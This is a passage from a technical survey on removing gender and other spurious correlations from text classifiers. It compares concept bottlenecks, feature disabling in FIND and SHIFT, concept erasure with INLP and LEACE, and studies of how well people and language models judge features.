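The output is W · ReLU(A(x)) + b, where A(x) holds the concept values. As in FIND, each concept's contribution to a class is its value times its weight. Unlike in FIND, the concept has a name before anyone looks at the examples that activate it. To remove a concept, a person switches off its unit or deletes its weights. The developers can then refit the final layer.

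The table shows percent accuracy with RoBERTa-base as the language model.

| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concept bottleneck without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |

The full bottleneck's accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below the ordinary model's, and slightly above it on two data sets. However, this depended on step 3, which uses the class labels to change the concept scores. Without that step, accuracy was up to five points below the ordinary model's.

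Step 3 also makes the names less reliable. A positive review that complains about the price gets a score of zero for "overpriced", so the unit learns something closer to "complains about the price in a negative review". In a surgeon-or-nurse classifier, a "bedside care" unit would have a target of zero for every surgeon, including those whose biographies mention bedside care. The unit could get closer to its targets by responding to "she", and deleting a separate "female" concept would not remove that influence.

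In a case study, Sun and colleagues deleted the unit named "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier because people disagree about what is expensive. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. According to another language model, 79% of those reviews complained about high prices, so the unit's name was mostly accurate.

The deletion probably reduced accuracy substantially. If the researchers used the standard Yelp test set of 38,000 reviews, the classifier made only about 740 mistakes before the deletion. In that case, at least 1,980 of the predictions that changed had been correct by the original labels, and overall accuracy would have fallen by about three points or more. Sun and colleagues do not report refitting the final layer, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy but could also have given more weight to related concepts, such as poor value.

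A language model might also choose the concepts more selectively. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng and colleagues have a language model repeatedly propose concepts while a statistical procedure searches for a useful set. They report that the resulting classifier is more robust than comparable interpretable models on data from other sources.

### Information that bypasses the bottleneck

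A chatbot cannot generate fluent text from a few hundred named concepts, so Sun and colleagues' version for text generation adds a layer of unnamed units alongside the concept layer. These units can still carry unwanted information after a person switches off the concept for it.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. They tested the result by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the generated text matched the chosen concept.

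| Training of the unnamed units | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Against the concept classifier | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |

The large improvement suggests that much of the concept information had been taking the other path. Some of it may still do so, because the small classifier is linear and could miss information that the units encode nonlinearly. Generated Yelp reviews also became less predictable to another language model, with a perplexity of 13.0 compared with 6.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant, since the perplexity of disfluent text can reach around 500.

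### Prototypes instead of concepts

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing similar training examples. It converts a text into a list of numbers, compares this list with those of a few representative examples, called prototypes, and chooses the class based on the closest ones. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) presents ProSeNet, which does this with a recurrent network. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the prototypes, and the researchers used these judgments to update the set. They report that the prototypes became easier to interpret without loss of performance.

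*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) applies the idea to transformers. Its Proto-Trex networks compare either whole sentences or shorter sequences of words. A sentence prototype is easy to read, but it may combine relevant and irrelevant content. If the prototype is "She cares for patients on the ward", a person cannot tell whether a new biography resembles it because of the pronoun or the work.

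Shorter prototypes can reduce this problem, because a person could reject a prototype about "she" and keep one about the ward. But removing a prototype changes only the examples used for comparison. The language model still encodes gender, so the network may still rate two biographies of women as more similar than their occupations justify. To change how the network measures similarity, developers would have to retrain the part that turns text into numbers, or project gender out of those numbers.

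## Does the model stop using what the disabled feature encoded?

Disabling a feature in FIND or SHIFT sets one number inside the network to zero. The model can still use the information that feature encoded if other features carry it too. For example, a surgeon-or-nurse classifier with its "she" feature disabled may still detect gender through features that looked harmless, and may even rely on gender more than before.

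### How disabling a feature can increase reliance on gender

An invented classifier with two learned features shows how this can happen. The first feature is g, which is 1 for biographies of women and −1 for biographies of men. The second is o + 0.8g, where o is the evidence about the occupation, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons. The classifier gives the first feature a weight of −0.8 and the second a weight of 1, and it predicts "nurse" when the total is positive:

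score = −0.8g + (o + 0.8g) = o

The gender terms cancel, so gender has no effect on the prediction. People who see a word cloud full of "she" and "her" for the first feature will rightly call it irrelevant. Once the developers disable it, the score becomes o + 0.8g.

| Biography | o | g | Original score | Score after disabling g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Male nurse | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
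| Female surgeon | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Male surgeon | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The original classifier labels all four examples correctly. The masked classifier gets the male nurse and the female surgeon wrong, so FPED and FNED both rise from 0 to 1. Refitting cannot fix this, because a new weight on the second feature multiplies o and 0.8g by the same amount, and a new constant shifts all four scores equally.

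The "she" feature's weight supported "surgeon", the opposite of the pattern in the training data, which suggests that the feature was correcting for something. Developers could look for such warning signs in the weights before they disable a feature.

This may be one reason the crowd's choices increased the measured bias of the abusive-language classifiers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues pointed to remaining features that detected abuse and gender together. The two explanations are compatible, since o + 0.8g is also a mixed feature, but the researchers did not test whether the disabled features had been cancelling part of the gender signal in the remaining features.

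People have no good choice when a feature mixes occupation and gender. If they keep the second feature, o + 0.8g, the model keeps a gender signal, and if they disable it, the model loses its evidence about the occupation. The best correction here would be to subtract 0.8g from it, which the original classifier already did.

### Later layers that compensate

FIND's mask is in the last layer, so no later part of the network can respond to it. SHIFT also disables features in earlier layers, and the layers after them can respond to the change.

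In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied what later layers do after an earlier layer's output is changed. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which relates words to one another, with that layer's output from other prompts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next token.

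Removing a layer lowered the score of the model's preferred token by less than the layer had contributed. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution. Other layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues ruled out training with randomly disabled parts as the explanation, because the model had not been trained that way.

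The experiment removed whole layers and concerned facts, not spurious correlations. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the same effect occurs for individual features. If it does, later layers could restore much of the influence of a gender feature disabled in SHIFT, before anyone refits the classifier.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in the model switches on to make the repair. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the true-or-false signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much other parts of the network contributed:

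contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the original signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the opposite one. "Own" is the part's contribution at the neutral point, and γ is its response to the signal. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the part lowers the score of the right answer by 0.3 in the intact model. When researchers neutralise the signal, the part raises the score by 0.2. It appears to compensate for the lost signal, although own and γ have not changed.

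Of the 81 parts that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues selected parts linked to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion may differ elsewhere, and most of their evidence comes from this one task. Still, the result shows that real language models contain parts that partly cancel one another, as in the linear example. Whether gender features behave this way is unknown.

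Their analysis also shows that zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for biographies of women and 1 for biographies of men. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero makes every biography look more typical of men than real biographies of men do. The problem is milder for an autoencoder feature that is 2 when "she" occurs and 0 otherwise, since zero only makes every text look as if it lacked the word. A new constant term can correct the resulting skew if the feature feeds directly into a linear classifier, but it may not if the altered value first passes through non-linear layers.

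### Redundant features

Suppose two features both equal the gender variable g, and the classifier gives each a weight of 0.5. Disabling one halves the effect of gender. If gender still helps on the training data, refitting can raise the other weight to 1 and restore the full effect.

Real networks can have many such duplicates. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that gender spanned dozens to hundreds of directions in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Many were harder to interpret than the difference between "he" and "she". A person who reads a short list of features is unlikely to find them all.

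Redundancy can also keep features off the list the person reviews. Suppose two gender features both have strength 2, and a later layer passes on only the larger value. Disabling either feature alone changes nothing, so each has a causal effect of zero. SHIFT ranks features by their estimated causal effect, so it might not show the person either one.

### Concepts that an autoencoder does not isolate

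Sparse autoencoders are supposed to give each pattern its own feature, but they can split a concept over several features or miss some of its instances. Karvonen and colleagues suspected this was happening when larger autoencoders scored worse. Results from Gadgil and colleagues on another task are consistent with this. They trained a classifier to detect the topic of news articles using features from a combination of eight autoencoders. Its accuracy was 75.9% with the single most informative feature and 80.3% with the best two, so the first feature had not captured everything the autoencoders represented about the topic.

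Like Paulo and Belrose, Gadgil and colleagues found that the features change from one training run to the next. They compared the direction of each feature in one large autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with the closest one in other runs. The average similarity was 0.27, where 1 means the same direction. Combining eight smaller autoencoders raised it to about 0.6.

Other features respond to more than one pattern. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature in an image classifier that responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Disabling it as a "landing gear" feature would also remove evidence about engines and the Boeing 737.

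The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the original activation with it can change the classifier's behaviour even when developers disable nothing. Sharma therefore also ran the classifier on reconstructions with every feature left on, to separate this distortion from the effect of disabling the feature. SHIFT avoids the distortion by keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

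Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether classifiers trained on autoencoder features detect concepts better than simple methods that use a language model's original activations. The tests covered difficult conditions, such as few labels, noisy labels or text from a different source. Autoencoder features helped on some data sets but gave no consistent advantage. They also helped to reveal spurious correlations in the data, but simple methods could do that too. The study tested detection, so it does not contradict SHIFT's results on removal, but it does mean that a developer who already has labels for the unwanted concept should try a simple method first.

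### Erasing a labelled concept

In concept erasure, developers label each training text with the unwanted concept, such as the person's gender, instead of choosing features to disable. A program then changes the whole representation so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the label.

Ravfogel and colleagues do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects the direction it uses out of the activations, and repeats this with a new classifier on what is left until no classifier does better than guessing. In the invented example, the first round removes g, as the mask does. Gender still influences o + 0.8g, so the second round removes that feature too, along with the evidence about the occupation. The damage is usually smaller in real networks, which have hundreds of dimensions.

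Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that achieves the same goal. For a concept with two values, their formula reduces to:

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here x is the activation, μ is its average, and Σ is the table of covariances between its entries. The list c holds the covariance of each entry with the concept. The fraction estimates the concept from the activation, and the formula subtracts this estimate from each entry, scaled by that entry's value in c.

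If gender and occupation are unrelated in the data and both have a variance of 1, c is (1, 0.8) in the invented example and the fraction equals g. LEACE therefore subtracts g from the first feature and 0.8g from the second:

(g, o + 0.8g) − (1, 0.8) × g = (0, o)

LEACE can remove part of a mixed feature, a correction that neither the mask nor INLP could make. It also changes the representation much less than INLP does. To erase 18 grammatical categories from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17.

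LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than one that ignores them. This applies to any convex measure of error, which includes the usual ones. Belrose and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The guarantee covers the data used to fit the formula, but it may not hold for new texts.

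A non-linear classifier may still succeed. Suppose a feature is 2 for half of the women and −2 for the other half, but 0 for all men. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier does better than guessing by these measures, but the feature's absolute value reveals gender perfectly. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

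*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. The method uses the network's gradients to move each activation to a point where the network gives the two values equal probability. But Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless developers know in detail how the data was generated.

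A linear guarantee is more useful in FIND's last layer, which is linear, than in the middle of a language model, where non-linear layers follow. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erase the concept at every layer in turn. They fit each correction to activations that already include the earlier corrections, because a change in one layer changes the activations in all later layers.

INLP and LEACE both need labels for the concept, so someone must first suspect that the model uses it. Developers could have people look for the concept in word clouds or autoencoder features, then label the texts for it and erase it with INLP or LEACE.

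### Gender can remain visible within an occupation

Even a perfect linear erasure can leave a classifier unfair, because equal averages for all men and all women do not imply equal averages for male and female nurses. Suppose 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, with o equal to 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and g equal to 1 for women and −1 for men. Occupation and gender then have a correlation of 0.6. When LEACE removes gender, it also removes the part of o that correlates with gender, which leaves o − 0.6g.

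| Biography | Share of that gender | o − 0.6g |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 80% | 0.4 |
| Female surgeon | 20% | −1.6 |
| Male nurse | 20% | 1.6 |
| Male surgeon | 80% | −0.4 |

The average score is 0 for both women and men, as LEACE guarantees. But anyone who knows that a biography describes a nurse can tell the person's gender from the score.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a score had the same average for male and female nurses, and also for male and female surgeons. The overall averages for women and men would then differ by 0.6 times the gap between the nurse and surgeon averages. They could be equal only if nurses and surgeons also had the same average, but then the score would contain no linear signal about occupation. Developers therefore have to choose between equality within each occupation and equality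 overall. FPED and FNED compare people with the same correct label, so equality within each occupation usually suits these metrics better.

This helps explain a result from *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies, then measured the gap between the shares of men and women in each occupation who were correctly recognised. The table shows a type of average of these gaps over all occupations.

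| Occupation classifier | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, even though the classifier was linear and received only representations from which LEACE had erased gender. LEACE's guarantee allows this because it covers averages over all biographies, not averages within an occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020 and suggested a variant of INLP in which each round predicts gender among people in a single, randomly chosen occupation.

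He and colleagues developed a similar variant of LEACE, which removes the differences within each class. In the invented example, it would leave only o. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After ordinary LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new variant recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost on the diagnosis after LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. These results are on images, and fitting the variant requires examples labeled for both the task and the concept.

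### Containing a signal and using it

Supporters of FIND and SHIFT can reply that a classifier only has to stop using gender, not lose all information about it. The linear example supports them. Both versions of the invented classifier compute a feature that contains gender, but gender affects the prediction only in the masked version. A test that tries to predict gender from the features would flag both versions, so it could not identify the harmful one.

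Developers can test whether the model uses a signal by changing the signal and checking whether the prediction changes. In the linear example, switching g from −1 to 1 leaves the original score unchanged but moves the masked score by 1.6. With real biographies, they could swap "she" and "he" and compare how much the prediction changes before disabling, after disabling and after refitting. A word swap leaves less obvious gender signals in place, such as the name of a women's college. It also suits some tasks better than others, since swapping the gender in a sexist tweet may change its correct label.

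Another test is to erase the concept from the corrected model and see whether its predictions change. Almost any change to a network does some damage, so the test needs a comparison with erasing random directions. Belrose and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA-7B and found that the model uses information about parts of speech. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text when they erased that information from every layer, but stayed at 0.69 when they erased random directions.

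The answer can depend on the method used to erase the feature. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. They doubt that the INLP result reflects grammar alone, because INLP also removed hundreds of other dimensions.

Neither test replaces error rates for each group on balanced data, a standard by which SHIFT's refitted classifiers did well.

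The reply is weaker if developers keep training the model. Retraining can make a classifier use information that it contains but previously ignored, and may do so if the training data still has the old imbalance. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests after every retraining.

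## How well do people judge features and rules?

FIND, SHIFT and HEIDL rely on people to decide what a model should ignore. People can decide wrongly because the summary of a feature misleads them or because they misjudge an accurate summary.

### Can the top examples mislead?

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT-base by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections. The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would probably have felt sure of the neuron's meaning.

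The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
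| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a readable pattern in a neuron or direction is poor evidence that the model treats it as a unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. As a result, the ten sentences that most activate almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection of sentences also has its own typical activations, so the topic changes with the collection. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

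The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection of sentences, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed it in all four collections. "She" was among the most consistent words, with a steady trend along 70 of the 768 neurons, so disabling one of these neurons would leave 69 others.

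FIND's word clouds are less exposed to this problem because each filter responds to at most four words and the phrases come from the classifier's own training texts. The cloud can still omit phrases that activate the feature in texts from another source. SHIFT is more exposed because its examples come from a large general collection, while the classifier reads biographies. Sparse autoencoders should produce features with a single meaning, but Korznikov and colleagues' result with random features is similar to the one with random directions, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

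A sensible precaution is to show top examples from the task's own texts next to examples from other sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows similar advice by using a varied collection of texts, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all come from one kind of text.

A written rule avoids this problem because people can read exactly when it applies. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Stumpf and colleagues found that people understood rules and keywords more easily than explanations based on similar training examples. But people still have to imagine which texts a rule would affect, as the experts did when they rejected "on" → "in".

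### Would people notice a shortcut they did not suspect?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious signals in images, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They called a model faulty only if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time.

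They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
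| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, or from approval to indecision. Only people who had the warning and saw concept scores rejected the model. Separate measurements showed that maps of highlighted pixels can also raise false alarms. The maps often marked the hospital tag even for a model that did not use it, so a person could "correct" a fault that did not exist.

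These results concern images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues, who found that the usefulness of attribution scores depended on the task and the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the signal is unknown, and suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect it.

Highlighted pixels or words can reveal a shortcut only if the chosen example contains it, and concept scores exist only for concepts someone has named. FIND's word clouds avoid both limits because they cover every feature.

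It is less certain that people would recognise an unsuspected shortcut in a word cloud. FIND's instructions for the surgeon-nurse task mentioned gender, and SHIFT's judges had built the biased data themselves, so neither experiment tested this. The newsgroup task provides better evidence, since workers could reject a cloud of posters' names because it fit neither Christianity nor atheism. A stronger test would show the same clouds to people who had been given a warning and people who had not, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their explanations.

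### What do people choose to correct?

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), Ghai and colleagues studied people's free-form written corrections. Participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve of them saw the model's prediction and a bar chart of the five attributes that most influenced it, such as age or occupation.

These twelve people left 258 comments over 480 trials, but 45% contained no usable feedback. Of the other 142, 81 were requests to change an attribute's weight and 28 were requests to remove an attribute, add one or reverse its effect. Only ten were about how attributes combine. Comments about weights typically mentioned a single attribute, often one that had surprised the participant, such as being married. Only one participant asked for an attribute that was missing from the chart. Most requests gave a direction but no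 amount, for instance that marital status should count "somewhat less".

Developers should not assume that people approve of a feature or rule they haven't commented on, or expect lay people to set weights accurately. FIND avoids both problems by having people choose a category for every word cloud. Retraining then sets the weights.

Explanations can also sway people's judgment. Participants who knew little about incomes accepted more wrong predictions with an explanation than with the prediction alone, while those who knew more accepted fewer. This is weak evidence, with only twelve people per condition and a p-value of 0.05. As a simple precaution, Ghai and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgment first.

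FIND already does something similar, because workers never see which class a feature supports. HEIDL instead shows people each rule's scores on the training data. A rule based on a spurious correlation would score well there, so people could approve it because of its scores.

### How should votes decide mixed cases?

People differ even in how readily they see a pattern. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. Because of such differences, Ghai and colleagues recommend checking several people's answers against one another.

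Votes work well for clear cases but less well for a feature that mixes gender and occupation. Suppose a feature's cloud contains "she supervises nursing students", its weights support "nurse", and the developers keep it only if at least six of ten workers answer "nurse". If workers answer independently, the outcome depends on how common that answer is among all possible workers:

| Workers who would answer "nurse" | Chance that the feature stays |
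|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | over 99% |

If 60% of workers support keeping the feature, another ten workers could easily reverse the decision. Asking 30 workers and requiring at least 16 votes would raise the chance of keeping it from 63% to 82%. The result would be more repeatable, but it would still only measure how many people associate the phrase with nursing. More votes would not settle whether the classifier should use a feature that also indicates gender, or remove a bias that most workers share.

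It would be clearer to ask separately which occupation the phrases fit and whether they reveal the person's gender. The developers could then decide how to treat features that do both. FIND's crowd answered only the first question, while the single annotator's policy relied on the second. The right policy depends on the task, since a detector of sexist abuse may need mixed features that a surgeon-nurse classifier can do without.

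### How much judging is necessary?

FIND collects ten answers for each feature, so the number of answers needed grows quickly in larger models. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough measure of how fast a person can judge features, though its features come from images. One researcher looked at ten components, which are combinations of learned features, for each class in ImageNet. Each class took about 45 seconds, or 4.5 seconds per component, and all the classes together took about 13 hours.

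The table applies that speed to text models. It is optimistic, since reading text usually takes longer than looking at pictures.

| What people judge | Features | Answers at ten each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FIND network | 30 | 300 | 23 minutes |
| BERT-base's final features | 768 | 7,680 | 9.6 hours |
| A large sparse autoencoder | 65,536 | 655,360 | 819 hours |
| SHIFT's short list for Pythia | 67 | 670 | 50 minutes |

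SHIFT keeps the work manageable because people judge only the features with the largest causal effects. But features are ranked by their average effect across texts, which can hide a shortcut.

A feature that matters a lot in only a few texts can rank low by average effect. If it is active in 1% of texts and has an effect of 2 in those texts, its average effect is 0.02, so it ranks below a feature with an effect of 0.05 in every text. Those few texts may be the ones the classifier treats unfairly.

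Opposite effects can also cancel when they are averaged. Disabling a "she" feature hurts predictions for female nurses and helps those for female surgeons. If the effect is +0.3 for each of 90 nurses and −0.9 for each of 30 surgeons, the average is zero and the feature is left off the list. This could happen with ordinary biographies, though not in SHIFT's own test, where every woman in the training set was a nurse. Averaging the absolute values would prevent the cancellation. If the developers have group labels, ranking features separately within each group would also help with rare cases.

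Neuhaus and colleagues rank components differently. For each component, a program creates an image that activates it strongly. People then see the ten components whose images the classifier assigns to the class most confidently. This ranking favours components that can trigger a prediction by themselves.

The first researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed only those components and reduced the list to 322, so the review could remove false alarms but could not find shortcuts that the first researcher had missed.

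The team then tested the judgments on new photographs. Several classifiers still labeled pictures of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird". Developers of text classifiers could run the same kind of test with short texts that contain the suspected signal and no evidence for either class.

### Can language models do the judging?

A language model could judge all 65,536 features of a large autoencoder without months of human work, and Wu and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4o-mini in 2025. The model approved a feature for "diverse cultural items", which is doubtful because any ten passages are likely to have something in common if the description is vague enough. People experience a similar illusion when they look at a feature's top examples.

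Developers can measure how often this happens by adding lists of random passages, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with people. If the language model confidently describes a pattern in many of them, its other descriptions deserve less trust. SAEBench's test, which checks whether a description predicts the feature's activity on new texts, can also catch vague descriptions. It does not check whether the feature is relevant to a task.

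The rate at which a language model agrees with people can be misleading, because one answer is often much more common than the other. SHIFT's judges rejected 55 of the 67 features on the Pythia list, so a language model that always answered "irrelevant" would agree with them on 82% of the features.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

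Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. The judge that always answers "irrelevant" has a kappa of 0. Suppose another language model rejects 50 of the 55 features that people rejected and 4 of the 12 that they kept. It agrees with people on 58 of 67 features, or 87%. Chance agreement is 70%, so kappa is 0.56. The two judges have similar raw agreement with people (82% and 87%), but only the second distinguishes the features people kept from those they rejected.

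If a language model's ratings closely match people's on a sample of features, that could justify letting it sort the full list. People would then check features from every category, including those rated relevant, because a shortcut wrongly rated relevant would otherwise stay in the classifier.

### Does giving feedback change people's trust?

Trust matters when the people who give feedback also use the model. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran two experiments with 180 participants each. A naive Bayes classifier sorted emails about hockey and baseball. Participants corrected its labels, suggested important words or gave no feedback. Half of them saw the three words that most influenced each prediction.

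When the classifier was about 76% accurate, feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, while explanations had the opposite effect. People especially disliked explanations they could not respond to. When the classifier was about 95% accurate, asking people for important words without showing them an explanation lowered trust.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found the opposite effect in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. When participants gave feedback to a simulated system that detected objects in images, they trusted the system less and rated its accuracy lower, whether or not it improved.

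The same researchers later proposed an explanation in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They argue that fixing an objective error, such as a missed face, makes the error more memorable. Choosing the words that best indicate a text's topic is more subjective, so it may feel more like teaching. When they repeated the experiment with passages about history and computer science, the kind of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

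The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the expanded face experiment, which reused the 2020 data for two of its four conditions, trust did not differ significantly, and the researchers reported that perceived accuracy did not either (p = 0.050). The significant difference was that people who redrew the boxes around faces thought the system had changed for the worse. The explanation also fits the email study poorly, because whether an email is about hockey is fairly objective too.

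Different comparison groups may also explain part of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues compared giving feedback with giving none. In the face experiments, the comparison group still marked every image as right or wrong, so the groups differed in how much correcting they had to do. Being able to give feedback could raise trust even if laborious corrections lower it.

None of these experiments asked people to judge learned features or replacement rules. Because the effects on trust are uncertain, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider it safer to collect feedback from developers or specialists on the team than from end users. If end users' knowledge is essential, they suggest surveying those users separately, without telling them that the explanations come from the system they use.

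## Which level of feedback controls spurious correlations best?

The experiments on word, feature and rule feedback do not show which level works best. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that had tested which way of updating a model suits which task, subject area or type of model. Most papers compared a model before and after correction, or several versions of one method. Marks and colleagues later compared SHIFT with several automatic methods, but not with human feedback on words or rules.

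The replication of SHIFT comes closer to a direct comparison because it tried two kinds of correction on the same task and language model. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles worked about as well as SHIFT with refitting, although the two results come from different layers. But nobody had to discover which words to delete, so the replication compares the corrections themselves rather than ways of getting feedback from people.

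### Why the published results cannot be ranked

Some experiments look comparable because they use the same data sets, but their details differ:

| Method | Task | Model | Training texts | Test texts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | Atheism or Christianity | Support vector machine | Newsgroup posts | 1,638 web pages | Accuracy |
| FIND | Atheism or Christianity | Convolutional network | 863 newsgroup posts without headers | 1,819 web pages | Macro F1 |
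| FIND | Surgeon or nurse | Convolutional network | 3,832 biographies with their natural imbalance | 1,278 biographies with a similar imbalance | Macro F1, FPED, FNED |
| SHIFT | Professor or nurse | Classifier on a language model | Only male professors and female nurses | Balanced biographies | Overall and worst-group accuracy |

The classifiers in the two religion experiments also differed before any feedback, when the support vector machine did little better than guessing on the web pages and FIND's networks already did fairly well. A larger gain from word deletion could simply mean that the original classifier was worse.

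SHIFT's task was harder than FIND's in that its training set contained no counterexamples, but easier in that professors and nurses write about very different things. SHIFT's high worst-group accuracy therefore can't be compared with FIND's smaller gaps between men and women.

Separate user studies would not be comparable even if they used identical data, because, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out, the interface, the wording of the questions, the participants and their pay all affect the results. They propose a standard benchmark. A fair test would give several groups of people the same classifier and the same amount of time. One group would mark words, another would judge features, a third would judge rules, and a control group would label more texts. The researchers would also need to measure the time and computation needed to produce the explanations and retrain the model. None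 of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey considered the efficiency of all these steps together.

### One phrase at three levels

FIND's crowd workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students". A hypothetical classifier illustrates what each kind of feedback can do about such a phrase. Its single filter covers four words. "She" adds 2.5 to the filter's value, "nursing" adds 1.5, and other words add nothing. The classifier subtracts 2 from the value and predicts "nurse" if the result is positive.

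| Text | Correct label | Filter value | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She supervises nursing students" | Nurse | 4.0 | 2.0 | Nurse |
| "He supervises nursing students" | Nurse | 1.5 | −0.5 | Surgeon |
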